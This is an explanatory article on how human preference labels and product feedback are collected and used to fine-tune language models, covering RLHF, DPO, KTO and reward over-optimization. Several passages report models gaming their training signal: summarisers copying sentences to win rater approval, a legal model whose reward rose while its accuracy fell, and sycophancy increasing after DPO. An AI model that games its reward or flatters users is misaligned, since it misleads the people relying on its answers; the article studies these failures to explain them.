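# Human preference data for fine-tuning language models, and how it differs from product analytics feedback

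## Two uses of people's reactions to a model's answers

A language model writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and the companies behind them collect people's reactions to the answers for two purposes. The first is training. People compare answers, usually for pay, and the developer adjusts the model to produce more answers like the ones they preferred. Records of these comparisons are called human preference data. The second is product analytics, which means measuring how people use a product in order to decide what to build or release. The data include thumbs-up clicks, edits to answers and return visits.

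Training changes a model's weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that set how strongly its internal units act on one another. In the first stage, pre-training, the developer runs an enormous amount of text through the model, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve the model's predictions of that text. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, call the result a "base model". A base model continues whatever text it is given, even if the text is a question. In an example from *The RLHF Book*, a textbook by the researcher Nathan Lambert, one large base model was given the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It gave George W. Bush's name, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and the calendar for 2009. A model with further training gave the name and the dates of Bush's two terms,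 then stopped.

That further training is post-training, which covers everything after the model has learned to predict text. Much of it is fine-tuning, which is more training on a smaller and more carefully chosen set of examples. Developers can fine-tune a model on good answers that people have written, and also on preference labels. A preference label is a person's recorded judgment, made for use in training, that one answer to a prompt (the text a user sends) is better than another. The developer asks this person, called a rater, to judge answers by written instructions. Labels are attractive in practice because, as Lambert explains in *Preference Data*, a chapter of the same book, telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one.

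Product analytics uses production signals, which are records of real use that may show whether an answer served the user. Some signals are explicit feedback, a reaction the user gives on purpose, such as a thumbs-down. Others are implicit feedback, behaviour from which an analyst infers a reaction, such as rewriting half of an answer before sending it on.

### One question, two records

Suppose a user asks a chat assistant whether to put all their savings into one company's stock. The model could answer in many ways. Answer A advises against it because the user would have nothing else to fall back on if the company did badly. Answer B praises the user's boldness.

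To get a preference label, the developer shows a rater the question, both answers and a scale. On a five-point scale that Lambert reproduces, 1 means A is much better than B, 3 is a tie, and 5 means B is much better. The rater enters 1, so the developer adds a preference pair to the training data. The pair consists of the question, answer A marked as chosen, and answer B marked as rejected.

The rater is supposed to follow the instructions rather than their own feelings about bold investors, so the same two answers can get different labels under different instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) includes part of the instructions that OpenAI gave to raters who evaluated its InstructGPT models. They list "Not giving bad real-world advice" as one mark of a harmless answer, and for most tasks they rank harmlessness and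 truthfulness above helpfulness. A rater who follows them has to mark B down, however pleasant it is to read. Those rules applied to the final evaluation. When labelling the training data, the raters put helpfulness to the user first. That rule probably favours A as well, though less firmly, since somebody could argue that B helped a user who wanted encouragement.

A label is also relative, since "chosen" only means that the rater preferred an answer to the others shown. Lambert points out that every answer in a comparison may be wrong. If the rater had seen B next to an answer that recommended borrowing money to buy more of the share, they might well have chosen B.

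Now suppose the assistant has been released and a user asks the same question. The product shows only answer B, and the user clicks thumbs-up. The product log records the time, the model version, the conversation and the click. Depending on what the company chooses to record, it may also show that the user copied the text, asked two more questions and came back the next morning. The log doesn't include answer A, because the user never saw it. It also doesn't show why the user clicked. The user may have already decided to buy and been glad of the support, or may have simply found the answer quick and clear. The company will almost certainly never learn whether the user lost the savings.

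The user knows things that the rater doesn't. For example, "all my savings" might be a month's pocket money. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their raters had not written the prompts and so could misjudge what the user wanted. The rater's record is therefore an outsider's judgment, made by comparing the answer with an alternative and applying a rule, and it doesn't directly measure the user's interests either.

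### How the two kinds of data differ

| | Preference labels | Product analytics feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To train the model | To decide what to build or release |
| Who gives the judgment | Raters, usually paid | Users, while getting on with something else |
| Comparison | Two or more answers to the same prompt | Usually none by the user; analysts compare averages between versions or periods |
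| Standard | The developer's written instructions | Whatever the user wanted or felt at the time |
| Answers covered | All those that the developer sends to raters, a small sample of what the model can produce | Very few for thumbs; many more for clicks and return visits |
| What the result changes | The model's weights | A decision by the product team |

Thumbs buttons sit under every answer, but hardly anyone uses them. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) followed 372 users of Cider Chat, a chat tool for software developers, for nine weeks. They had about 36,000 exchanges with it and rated around 200, or 0.6%. In a set of AI tools for scientific research, users gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on fewer than 2% of reports, according to *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (2026). The researchers measured success by clicks on links instead. Users clicked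 links on at least 15% of one tool's reports, and those who did were more likely to return than users who gave a thumbs-up. This is a sensible way for a product team to pick a metric, but the team then has to guess what a click means, whereas a thumbs rating, though rare, states the user's opinion.

The few users who do click are not a representative sample of all users. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) reports that 76% of thumbs ratings for Claude, Anthropic's assistant, were positive in October 2024, and 73% in November. These figures don't show that three in four users were satisfied, because the people who rate answers select themselves and the conversations they rate may differ from typical ones. The paper warns against comparing such rates with figures for general traffic, but considers trends within the thumbs data informative. With preference labels, the developer decides which answers are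 judged. That doesn't make the sample representative, but the developer can explain how it was chosen.

People are also judging different things in the two cases. Bengio and colleagues distinguish a model, such as GPT-5, from a system, such as ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other software. A rater comparing two answers judges two pieces of text. A user deciding whether to come back tomorrow is responding to the whole system, so a new layout or a faster server can change that decision even if every answer stays the same.

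OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company ordinarily uses product data. Before releasing a new version of ChatGPT's model, it runs an A/B test on a small number of users, assigning them at random to two versions and comparing metrics such as thumbs ratings, choices between two answers shown side by side, and patterns of use. The thumbs-up on answer B adds one to a count. If the version that tends to produce answers like B collects more thumbs-ups than the other, the team has a reason to release it. The click helps the team choose between two finished models but doesn't change the weights of either, whereas the rater's label on A goes into a training run and helps make a different model.

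The same interface can collect either kind of data. ChatGPT sometimes shows a user two answers and asks which is better, much as a developer would ask a rater. Lambert notes that some applications use these choices directly for training, while others use them only to evaluate models against each other. Unlike a thumbs-up, such a choice compares two answers, but the user has no written standard to follow, so someone who likes being praised for boldness can pick the answer that offers it.

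### From simulated robots to chat assistants

Training on comparisons began in reinforcement learning, a method in which a program tries out actions and receives a numerical reward based on how well it did. For many tasks, nobody knows how to write a formula for that reward. The RLHF Book names TAMER, a 2008 system in which people scored a program's actions as it performed them, as an early solution. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used comparisons instead of scores because people gave them more consistently. A person watched two clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one, called them equal, or declined to compare them. A separate neural network, the reward model, learned to predict these choices, and its predictions served as the reward. With 900 comparisons, in less than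 an hour, a simulated robot learned to do backflips, for which it is hard to write a reward formula. People had to keep making comparisons during training, though. When all the comparisons came from the start of training, a program playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to extremely long rallies.

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the method to GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. Raters picked the best of four continuations of a passage from a book. About 5,000 picks were enough to make the model's prose more cheerful or more vivid, and people preferred the new version to the original 86% of the time. When the researchers trained models to summarise, using 60,000 picks, the models became what they called "smart copiers", which lifted whole sentences from the source.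 The researchers had told raters to penalise inaccuracy but had not told them to penalise copying, and copied sentences are usually accurate. Raters even preferred the copies to summaries that people had written. The models had learned to produce what raters rewarded, which was not what the researchers had hoped they would reward. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, responded by working much more closely with raters, giving them detailed instructions, a shared chat room and regular comments on their work. They collected 64,832 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. Raters then preferred the trained model's summaries to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had only imitated human summaries.

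InstructGPT extended the method from summaries to whatever OpenAI's customers asked for. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote good answers for the model to imitate. The contractors then ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to each of some 33,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a reward model on the rankings. They then used reinforcement learning to adjust the language model to raise its reward-model score, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT model to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. Raters agreed with one another on only about 73% of comparisons, so for roughly one comparison in four the label depended on who made it. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, it said it had used the same methods, with slight differences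 in how it collected the data.

RLHF is now one of several parts of post-training. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which dates from 2023, trains a model on preference pairs without a separate reward model, and developers put growing effort into tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer. The boundary between the two uses of people's reactions has also blurred, because some developers now train on production signals. Search engines used such signals earlier; Stiennon and colleagues cite work from 2002 that used clicks to improve the ranking of results. Midjourney, an image generator, offers several pictures for each request and, by Lambert's account, fine-tunes on the ones that users select. In April 2025, OpenAI added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT to the rewards used to train an update of its GPT-4o model, so the clicks it had been counting in A/B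 tests now also affected the model's weights.

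## How a comparison between two answers changes a model

In the savings example, the rater's judgment became a preference pair, with answer A chosen and answer B rejected. Training algorithms work by making some number larger or smaller, so developers need to turn this preference into a number. To do that, they rely on an assumption about how people choose.

### From a choice to a score

The assumption is that every answer has a hidden score, and that people usually, though not always, pick the answer with the higher one. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, makes this exact:

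P(A beats B) = σ(score of A − score of B)

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. If two answers have equal scores, a rater has a 50% chance of preferring each one. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%, and a three-point lead raises it to 95%. If A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.4, A leads by 0.8 and has a 69% chance of being preferred.

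The 69% depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding ten points to both leaves it unchanged. A score of 1.2 therefore doesn't mean that an answer is good, and neither does a "chosen" label.

Nobody knows the hidden scores, so the developer trains a reward model to estimate them. As Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the usual practice, the reward model starts as a copy of a language model that the developer has already fine-tuned on good answers. The developer adds a final layer that outputs a single number. During training, the reward model scores both answers in a pair, and the Bradley-Terry formula converts the two scores into a probability that the chosen answer wins. The loss, which is the number that training tries to lower, is minus the natural logarithm of that probability:

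loss = −log σ(score of chosen − score of rejected)

With the scores above, the rater's label gives a loss of −log 0.69, or 0.37. If the rater had preferred B, the same scores would give a much larger loss, and training would raise B's score and lower A's.

| | Rater chose A | Rater chose B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the reward model gave to the chosen answer | 69% | 31% |
| Loss | 0.37 | 1.17 |
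| Effect of training on the scores | A's lead grows | A's lead shrinks |
| Relative strength of the push | 0.31 | 0.69 |

The strength of the push equals the probability that the reward model gave to the losing answer, so a label that contradicts the current scores moves them more than one that agrees. If 100 raters judge the same pair and 69 choose A, training on this pair settles where A leads by 0.8 and the reward model gives A a probability of 0.69. At that point, the 69 labels for A push its lead up with a total strength of 69 × 0.31, and the other 31 push it down with an equal strength of 31 × 0.69. Disagreement among raters therefore narrows the gap between scores, whether they disagreed about values or some of them misread the question.

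The reward model doesn't receive the strength of the rater's preference. The rater called A "much better", but "slightly better" would have produced the same pair. Lambert notes that one early project offered raters eight degrees of preference but trained only on which answer they preferred. A ranking loses less information, because it can be converted into a pair for every two answers, which gives 36 pairs for nine answers.

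### From a score to different answers

The reward model can now score any answer, including ones that no rater has seen, but the language model hasn't changed yet. Reinforcement learning changes it. The language model, called the policy in this role, writes an answer to a prompt. The reward model scores the answer, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The cycle then repeats with other prompts. Because this cycle doesn't involve raters, tens of thousands of comparisons can guide training on far more answers.

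If the score were the only goal, the policy could drift towards strange text that the reward model happens to rate highly. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The full RLHF objective is to maximise:

average score − β × (KL divergence from the starting model)

KL divergence measures how differently two models distribute their answers. It is calculated from answers the trained policy writes, by dividing the policy's probability of writing each answer by the starting model's probability, taking the natural logarithm, and averaging over many answers. Two identical models have a divergence of zero. An answer that has become 7.4 times as likely contributes 2 to the average, since the natural logarithm of 7.4 is about 2. If β, the weight on the KL penalty, is 0.1, that answer needs an extra 0.2 points from the reward model to offset the penalty.

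According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate and stops the policy from collapsing into one high-scoring answer per prompt.

The choice of β strongly affects how often the trained model gives each answer. Suppose a model can give only answer A or answer B to the savings question and starts out giving each half the time. The exact solution to the objective multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(score/β), then rescales the results so that they add up to 100%. With β at 1, the trained model gives A 69% of the time, matching the raters. With β at 0.5 it gives A 83% of the time, and with β at 0.1, 99.97%. A small β can therefore turn a modest majority among raters into near-certainty in the model, which then almost never gives the answer that three in ten raters preferred.

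### Direct preference optimization

RLHF requires the developer to train a separate reward model and then have the policy write huge numbers of answers during training. DPO removes both steps. It begins with the exact solution just described, written for any prompt:

new probability = starting probability × e^(score/β) / Z

Z is the rescaling term, the sum that makes the probabilities add up to 100%. For a real language model, calculating Z would mean adding up over every text it could possibly write, so nobody can use the formula to go from scores to a policy. Rafailov and colleagues used it in the opposite direction. Taking logarithms and solving for the score gives:

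score = β × log(new probability / starting probability) + β × log Z

Any policy can therefore be read as the best policy for some set of scores, and the logarithm of the ratio, or log-ratio, gives the score up to the unknown Z. But Z depends only on the prompt, and the two answers in a preference pair share a prompt. Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between their scores, so Z cancels:

P(chosen beats rejected) = σ(β × (log-ratio of chosen − log-ratio of rejected))

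The DPO loss, like a reward model's loss, is the negative logarithm of this probability. But DPO computes the probability from the policy itself, so training to lower the loss changes the policy's weights.

Suppose β is 0.1 and training is partly done. The policy is now 7.4 times as likely as the starting model to write answer A, a log-ratio of +2, and one-twentieth as likely to write answer B, a log-ratio of −3. The difference is 5, and multiplying by β gives a margin of 0.5. The logistic function converts this to a 62% probability that A is preferred, with a loss of 0.47. Before training, both log-ratios were zero, the probability was 50% and the loss was 0.69. Further training on this pair makes A more likely and B less likely, but the push weakens as the probability approaches 100%. Rafailov and colleagues found that the language model could degenerate without this weakening.

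Because the loss depends only on the margin, it can fall even when the policy becomes less likely to write the answer that the rater chose. Log-ratios of −1 and −6, for example, give the same margin of 0.5. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) discusses earlier findings that both answers in a pair often become less likely during training. The lost probability must go to other answers, which may never have appeared in any comparison. The paper's experiments suggest that some decline is harmless and even necessary for improvement, but that quality drops if the decline goes too far.

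In the original tests, on models of up to 6 billion parameters (weights), DPO did at least as well as standard RLHF at controlling sentiment, summarising and holding short dialogues, and it is much simpler to run. Its main limitation is that the pairs are fixed before training begins. If another model wrote them, the policy learns from mistakes it might never have made, while its own mistakes go uncorrected. To reduce the mismatch, the DPO paper recommends first fine-tuning the starting model on the chosen answers. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for post-training, uses reinforcement learning instead of DPO so that the reward applies to answers the policy has just written.

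### Learning from a single thumbs-up

In the product log from the savings example, a user saw only answer B and clicked thumbs-up. Neither method above can use this click, because there is no second score to subtract. In *KTO*, Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) designed a loss for single answers marked good or bad. KTO stands for Kahneman-Tversky optimization, after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory describes how people judge gains and losses relative to a reference point.

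KTO also uses a reference point, which takes the place of the rejected answer. It is an estimate of how far the policy has drifted from the starting model in general. In their simplest form, the losses are:

loss for a good answer = 1 − σ(β × (log-ratio − reference))

loss for a bad answer = 1 − σ(β × (reference − log-ratio))

Say the log-ratio for answer B is +2, the reference is 1 and β is 0.1. The thumbs-up gives a loss of 0.48, which training lowers by making B more likely. A thumbs-down would give a loss of 0.52, which training would lower by making B less likely. The policy can't reduce its losses on good answers by crudely raising their probabilities, because that increases the general drift and so raises the reference too. It has to learn what distinguishes the good answers from the rest.

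KTO suits thumbs data because it doesn't need pairs, and the developer can correct for an imbalance between good and bad marks by weighting them. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend that the total weight of the good examples be between one and one and a half times that of the bad ones. If three-quarters of thumbs are positive, as they were for Claude in late 2024, each thumbs-down should count two to three times as much as a thumbs-up. The losses also flatten out at the extremes, so a thumbs-up has almost no effect when the policy has become extremely unlikely to write the answer. That limits the damage from accidental clicks, but the policy may also fail to learn from unusual answers that it should learn from.

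In the paper's experiments, KTO matched or beat DPO across models with 1 to 30 billion parameters, with GPT-4 judging the answers. With one 7-billion-parameter model, KTO still did better than DPO after the researchers discarded 90% of the good examples. In another experiment, they kept only one answer per prompt, which cut the data by 72%. That KTO model won 63% of comparisons against reference answers, compared with 60% for DPO, a difference within the margin of error.

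However, the researchers got most of their good and bad marks by splitting preference pairs, labeling each chosen answer good and each rejected answer bad. They used no thumbs clicks from a live product, so the results show that training can work with marks on single answers, but not that users' clicks contain the right judgments. Splitting pairs also hides a weakness of single marks. In a comparison, both answers respond to the same prompt, so a hard question or an irritable user affects them equally. A lone thumbs-down may be a reaction to the question's difficulty rather than the answer's quality, and KTO has no second answer to the same prompt for comparison.

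Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend KTO when each answer is simply marked good or bad, especially if one mark is much more common than the other. For preference pairs, they expect DPO to do better if the labels are consistent and KTO if they are noisy or contradictory.

### When the score rises and quality falls

All these methods raise a number that stands in for what people want. Suppose raters usually preferred answers about savings that contained a warning. A reward model may learn to give higher scores to answers with warnings, and training then pushes the policy towards answers with five warnings, even though raters never compared any answers like that. Researchers call it over-optimization when the reward-model score goes up while the answers get worse.

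Measuring reward model overoptimisation with people would be expensive, since researchers would need new human judgments at every stage of many training runs. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first systematic measurement by replacing the people with a model. They treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project as the truth and called it the "gold" model. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers and used most of the labels to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, which stood in for the imperfect reward models of real projects. They then optimised a policy against each smaller model and scored the results with the gold model.

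They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. In both cases the gold score rose at first and then fell, while the small model's score kept rising. For best-of-n, a simple formula fitted the curve:

gold score = d × (a − b × d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and a and b are constants that depend on the reward model. Quality peaks when d reaches a/(2b) and returns to its starting level when d is twice that. The researchers chose this formula using data for n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted results for n up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning, the last d in the formula becomes log d.

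Larger reward models and more labels gave higher peaks. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, though, reward models of every size did little better than chance. For a given amount of drift, policies trained with the KL penalty scored no better on the gold model than policies trained without it, so the penalty's effect was much like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend heavily on their settings. Still, it suggests that developers shouldn't rely on the penalty to prevent over-optimization and need some independent measure of quality to decide when to stop training.

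The decline requires errors beyond random noise in the reward model, such as scores that are far too high for unfamiliar answers. If each score were the true quality plus some noise, the top-scoring answer would tend to be one whose score was too high by chance. Under the usual assumptions about noise, quality would then improve by less than the score suggested, but it would keep improving. In simulations reported in *Chasing the Tail* (2025), reward models that put the very best answers in the wrong order looked acceptable at first, but performance collapsed as the policy drifted further. A reward model that ranked only the top 10% of answers correctly came close to the best possible result. A developer therefore gains little from a reward model that can only separate good answers from terrible ones.

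DPO has the same problem, despite having no separate reward model. In the 2024 experiments, Rafailov and colleagues trained models of three sizes to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, and had GPT-4 compare the summaries with human-written ones. Quality again rose and then fell as the models drifted. When the penalty for drift was weak, most runs were at their best after a quarter of the training data. The smallest model deteriorated soonest. The researchers could not detect the decline from the training statistics. A DPO-trained model's accuracy at ranking the answers in preference pairs was almost unrelated to how well it wrote.

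One remedy is to collect new comparisons on the policy's latest answers and retrain the reward model. In simulations with a gold model, *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that over-optimization diminished with each round, but the improvement levelled off after three rounds and the problem never disappeared.

More data also helps, but with steeply diminishing returns. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the 2022 design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable quality grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. By that formula, going from 10,000 comparisons to 100,000 adds slightly less than going from 1,000 to 10,000, and requires ten times as many new labels. The pattern held when random noise reversed a third of the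 labels. Aouad and colleagues picked answers from a fixed pool rather than training a policy, and left tests with human labels to future work.

These experiments use gold models and GPT-4 in place of people, so they can't show when real users would notice the answers getting worse. In some fields, answers can be checked against known correct ones, which is a more reliable test. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a model trained to answer legal questions. Within the first 45 training steps, its reward rose while its accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 50% to 33%. By the end of training, on a larger set of 320 questions, 141 answers had gone from right to wrong and only 4 from wrong to right. The answers had also become longer, with more citations and legal jargon. Whatever the source of the reward, the case shows that a model's answers can look convincing even as they become less accurate.

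### What human labels still do

In the InstructGPT recipe of 2022, the reward came entirely from human comparisons, but developers now have several other sources. For mathematics and code, a program can check an answer against a known solution or run tests on it. For open-ended tasks, developers increasingly use rubrics. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) explains that a rubric splits the quality of an answer into explicit criteria, and that a language model judges each one and combines the results into a score. This makes the reward only as reliable as the model's judgments. Language models can also replace human raters in choosing between two answers.

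The report on *Olmo 3* (2025), a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, describes preference pairs made without raters. The Olmo 3 reasoning models learn first from written examples, then from preference pairs through DPO, and finally from reinforcement learning. For each of 200,000 prompts, the developers took the chosen answer from a strong model, Qwen3 32B, and the rejected answer from a weak one in the same family, Qwen3 0.6B. They assumed that the strong model's answer was better, without comparing the two.

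The contrast between the answers mattered more than the quality of the chosen one. When the developers fine-tuned an early 7-billion-parameter version to imitate the strong model's answers, its average score on ten benchmarks fell from 70.3 to 64.5. Using the same kind of answers as the chosen half of preference pairs instead raised the average to 72.9. Preference pairs can therefore improve a model even when imitating the chosen answers makes it worse, and they require no human judgment if the developer has another reason to believe that one answer is better.

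For the last stage, the Olmo team used about 100,000 prompts in mathematics, coding, instruction following and general chat. Programs checked the answers where possible, and a language model judged the rest. The team dropped the KL penalty and reports that this caused no over-optimization. The model did over-optimize when trained on a single kind of task. When the team rewarded it only for following precise instructions, it got better at that but worse at general chat. Mixing the tasks prevented the decline.

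Checkable rewards don't replace preference training everywhere. In Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct, a version for ordinary conversation, the final stage of training raised the score on a 2025 mathematics competition from 23.3 to 57.9. Preference training had raised the model's score on AlpacaEval, a test of chat quality in which a language model picks the better answer, from 42.2 to 69.7, but the final stage lowered it to 59.8. This fits the RLHF Book's account, in which preference training is mainly used for style and other qualities that are hard to specify, while checkable rewards improve performance on tasks with right answers.

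Replacing human raters with models doesn't remove the faults people associate with human approval, such as sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) examined sycophancy in Olmo 3, whose preference data consisted of 125,000 pairs from a strong and a weak model, 125,000 pairs judged by a GPT model, and 10,000 longer conversations. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled after DPO and stayed high through the final stage. Training on the GPT-judged pairs alone produced less sycophantic agreement than training on the strong-weak pairs alone, so how a developer makes artificial labels affects the result.

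In other projects, human labels still matter but enter earlier. *Rufus-Air* collected no new human judgments and took its reward from Skywork-Reward-V2, an existing public reward model, so any human preferences in that reward came from the people who built that model. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) used human comparisons of research reports to train a model that writes rubrics. A language model then applies those rubrics to produce the reward for training another model to write reports.

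According to *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), most providers still depend heavily on RLHF but disclose little about the process. Lambert writes that professional workforces produce the preference datasets for the most popular models, and that nobody outside the companies knows the balance between human and AI labels in the latest ones. Many new teams skip human labels because they are expensive and difficult to collect, and use AI feedback or existing reward models instead. Apart from comparisons, developers mainly pay people to write prompts and to produce data on tasks that are still difficult for the best models.

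## Collecting preference labels

Before raters start work, a team that pays for human labels has to define what makes one answer better than another, choose the prompts and answers to show, design the rating form, and decide whom to hire. Mistakes are expensive because changing the instructions or answers usually means paying for new labels.

### Writing down what "better" means

In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) reviewed the public documentation of six model families, including GPT, Claude and Gemini, and found that all the developers wanted their models to be helpful, harmless and truthful. The developers rarely explained which aim should take priority when they conflict. Raters often face such conflicts, and without a ranking each rater has to make one up.

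OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, is a much more detailed standard. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (OpenAI, October 2026) introduced a version built around five values: being faithful to what people intend, doing as little harm as possible, being honest and open, helping people make their own choices, and acting with care. The update also dropped most of the rules about style, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026). Raters still have to choose between chatty and terse answers, so they must rely on the rater guide or their own taste.

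Values alone aren't enough to decide which of two answers is better. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), written before the update, calls "Be honest" a good value but "not a complete decision procedure". By its test, a rule is usable if one reader can take a realistic prompt and write an answer that another reader recognises as clearly inside or outside the rule. To help with this, the Spec includes short examples that closely resemble preference pairs, usually with one acceptable answer and one unacceptable one. For example, when a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company, the acceptable answer supplies the plan, and the unacceptable one insists on discussing ethics first.

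Raters also need to know which rules a user can override. The Spec separates hard rules, which nobody outside OpenAI can change, from defaults. For instance, the model shouldn't normally insult people, but if a user asks for a roast, it should generally comply. A rater who marked down the roast for being rude would be enforcing a default that the user had overridden.

The savings question shows how a developer could get from values to instructions. Answer A advised against putting everything into one company's stock, and answer B praised the user's boldness. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a relevant passage from the new version. In it, OpenAI warns against a model that "optimizes for immediate approval", but also against one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The model can raise facts that might change the user's mind, but the decision belongs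 to the user. The instructions in this table are illustrations, not OpenAI's own:

| Part of the standard | Instruction for raters | Effect on the savings question |
|---|---|---|
| Don't tell people what they want to hear | Mark down praise that nothing in the prompt supports | B loses for praising boldness |
| Leave decisions to the user | Mark down answers that refuse to help with a lawful choice | An answer that won't discuss the purchase loses to A |
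| Be warm, but tell no white lies | Reward friendly wording unless it hides a risk | A friendly warning beats a cold one, and both beat B |

These instructions make the choice between A and B so easy that raters would learn very little from the pair. Similarly, Mowshowitz's main complaint about the new Spec is that many of the added examples have obvious answers and don't help with difficult cases. A better example for a rater guide would be a user who has already decided to buy the stock and asks how to place the order. One answer lists the steps, and the other lists the same steps after a sentence about the risk. Some raters would see that sentence as honest and others as a lecture, so the guide needs to include the case and specify which answer raters should prefer.

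Some tasks need their own rating rules. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a public dataset from the chip maker NVIDIA. Its raters judged code partly on whether it had enough comments and followed an established coding style. Raters working in languages other than English had to mark down answers in the wrong language. Raters could also check facts with a search engine. Raters who are told to prefer accurate answers but can't check them easily end up preferring answers that sound accurate.

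### Choosing the prompts

Developers can take prompts from real use or pay people to write them. Real prompts include requests that developers would not have thought of. Wang and colleagues took real prompts from two public collections of chatbot conversations. ShareGPT has about 90,000 conversations and ends in April 2023, and WildChat has a million and ends in April 2024.

Those dates matter because people ask for what they think a model can do. ChatGPT was weaker in languages other than English before April 2023, and Wang and colleagues suspect that users kept their requests in those languages simple. Simple requests may also produce smaller differences between models for raters to judge. A developer who relies on old logs may therefore collect few labels on the difficult work that people now give models.

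Purpose-written prompts can target subjects that are rare in the logs. For Community Alignment, a public dataset from Meta, researchers asked participants to talk to the model about something that was important to them or represented their values, such as religion, family or politics, and also supplied some prepared prompts. When *PLURAL* (2026) compared its newer multi-country dataset with Community Alignment, it used only the participants' own prompts, since the prepared ones might not bring out people's values at all. Purpose-written prompts are less realistic, however, because someone asked to raise a subject of personal importance will write different prompts from someone who needs a cover letter.

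It's an open question whether the person who writes a prompt should also judge the answers. Lambert credits the researcher John Schulman with raising it. The concern is sycophancy, since people may reward an answer for agreeing with an opinion they have just expressed. But having different people write and judge makes long live conversations impractical, because someone has to choose an answer before the conversation can continue.

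Developers also decide which prompts to leave out. NVIDIA's team removed conversations with harmful or illegal content, profanity, stereotypes or personal information before raters saw them. This reduced the risk to raters but left the dataset of little help in teaching a model how to respond to a dangerous request. According to Chalkidis, developers generally publish few details about how they select prompts.

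### Choosing the answers

To improve a particular model, raters should usually compare that model's own recent answers, known as on-policy data. Models write differently, and Lambert reports that labels on a closely related model's answers work better in training than labels on answers from a mixed pool. Timing is difficult because the model, the raters and the training software all have to be ready in the same few weeks, and data that the team can't use promptly often becomes outdated.

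A public dataset can't be on-policy for everyone who downloads it. For each HelpSteer3 prompt, Wang and colleagues took answers from two models in a pool of 17, which ranged from 2 billion to 340 billion parameters. Using two models instead of one also makes near-duplicate answers less likely. Lambert reproduces two ChatGPT answers so similar in content that a choice between them would be mostly noise.

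Even a large pool of responses can lack the one a rater would have liked best. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2025), the paper behind Community Alignment, gives the example of a user who writes about struggling with a loss. Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one. If the models write only secular replies, the data can't capture the preference for a religious one, however many religious raters take part.

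To test how common this is, the researchers had the polling company YouGov recruit 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or help with writing, and picked one of four answers to each. Two answers leaned towards opposite values, one was balanced, and one was the unedited output of a Llama model. Most prompts tested preferences along one of two scales from the World Values Survey, either from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones, or from economic and physical security to self-expression.

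In every country, people's choices centred on the balanced answers but spread widely in all directions. But when 21 leading models answered the same prompts in English, almost all their answers leaned secular and self-expressive, which matched only 41% of people's preferences. A language model classified the answers, and it was right on 80% to 91% of those that the researchers had labelled themselves. The 41% is therefore approximate, but classification errors would have to run heavily in one direction to make all 21 models lean the same way.

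Developers usually obtain several answers by sampling the same model repeatedly at a high temperature, a setting that makes its choice of words more random. In one study, more random wording didn't reliably lead to more varied values. On average, only 15% of four-answer sets included an answer with traditional values, and 30% included one that put security first. When the researchers instead asked a model to write four answers at once "that represent diverse values", the shares rose to 60% and 53%. They also trained models on both kinds of set, using DPO and other methods. The varied sets were much better for steering the models towards any of the four values, and varied answers from one model worked better than ordinary answers from 21 models.

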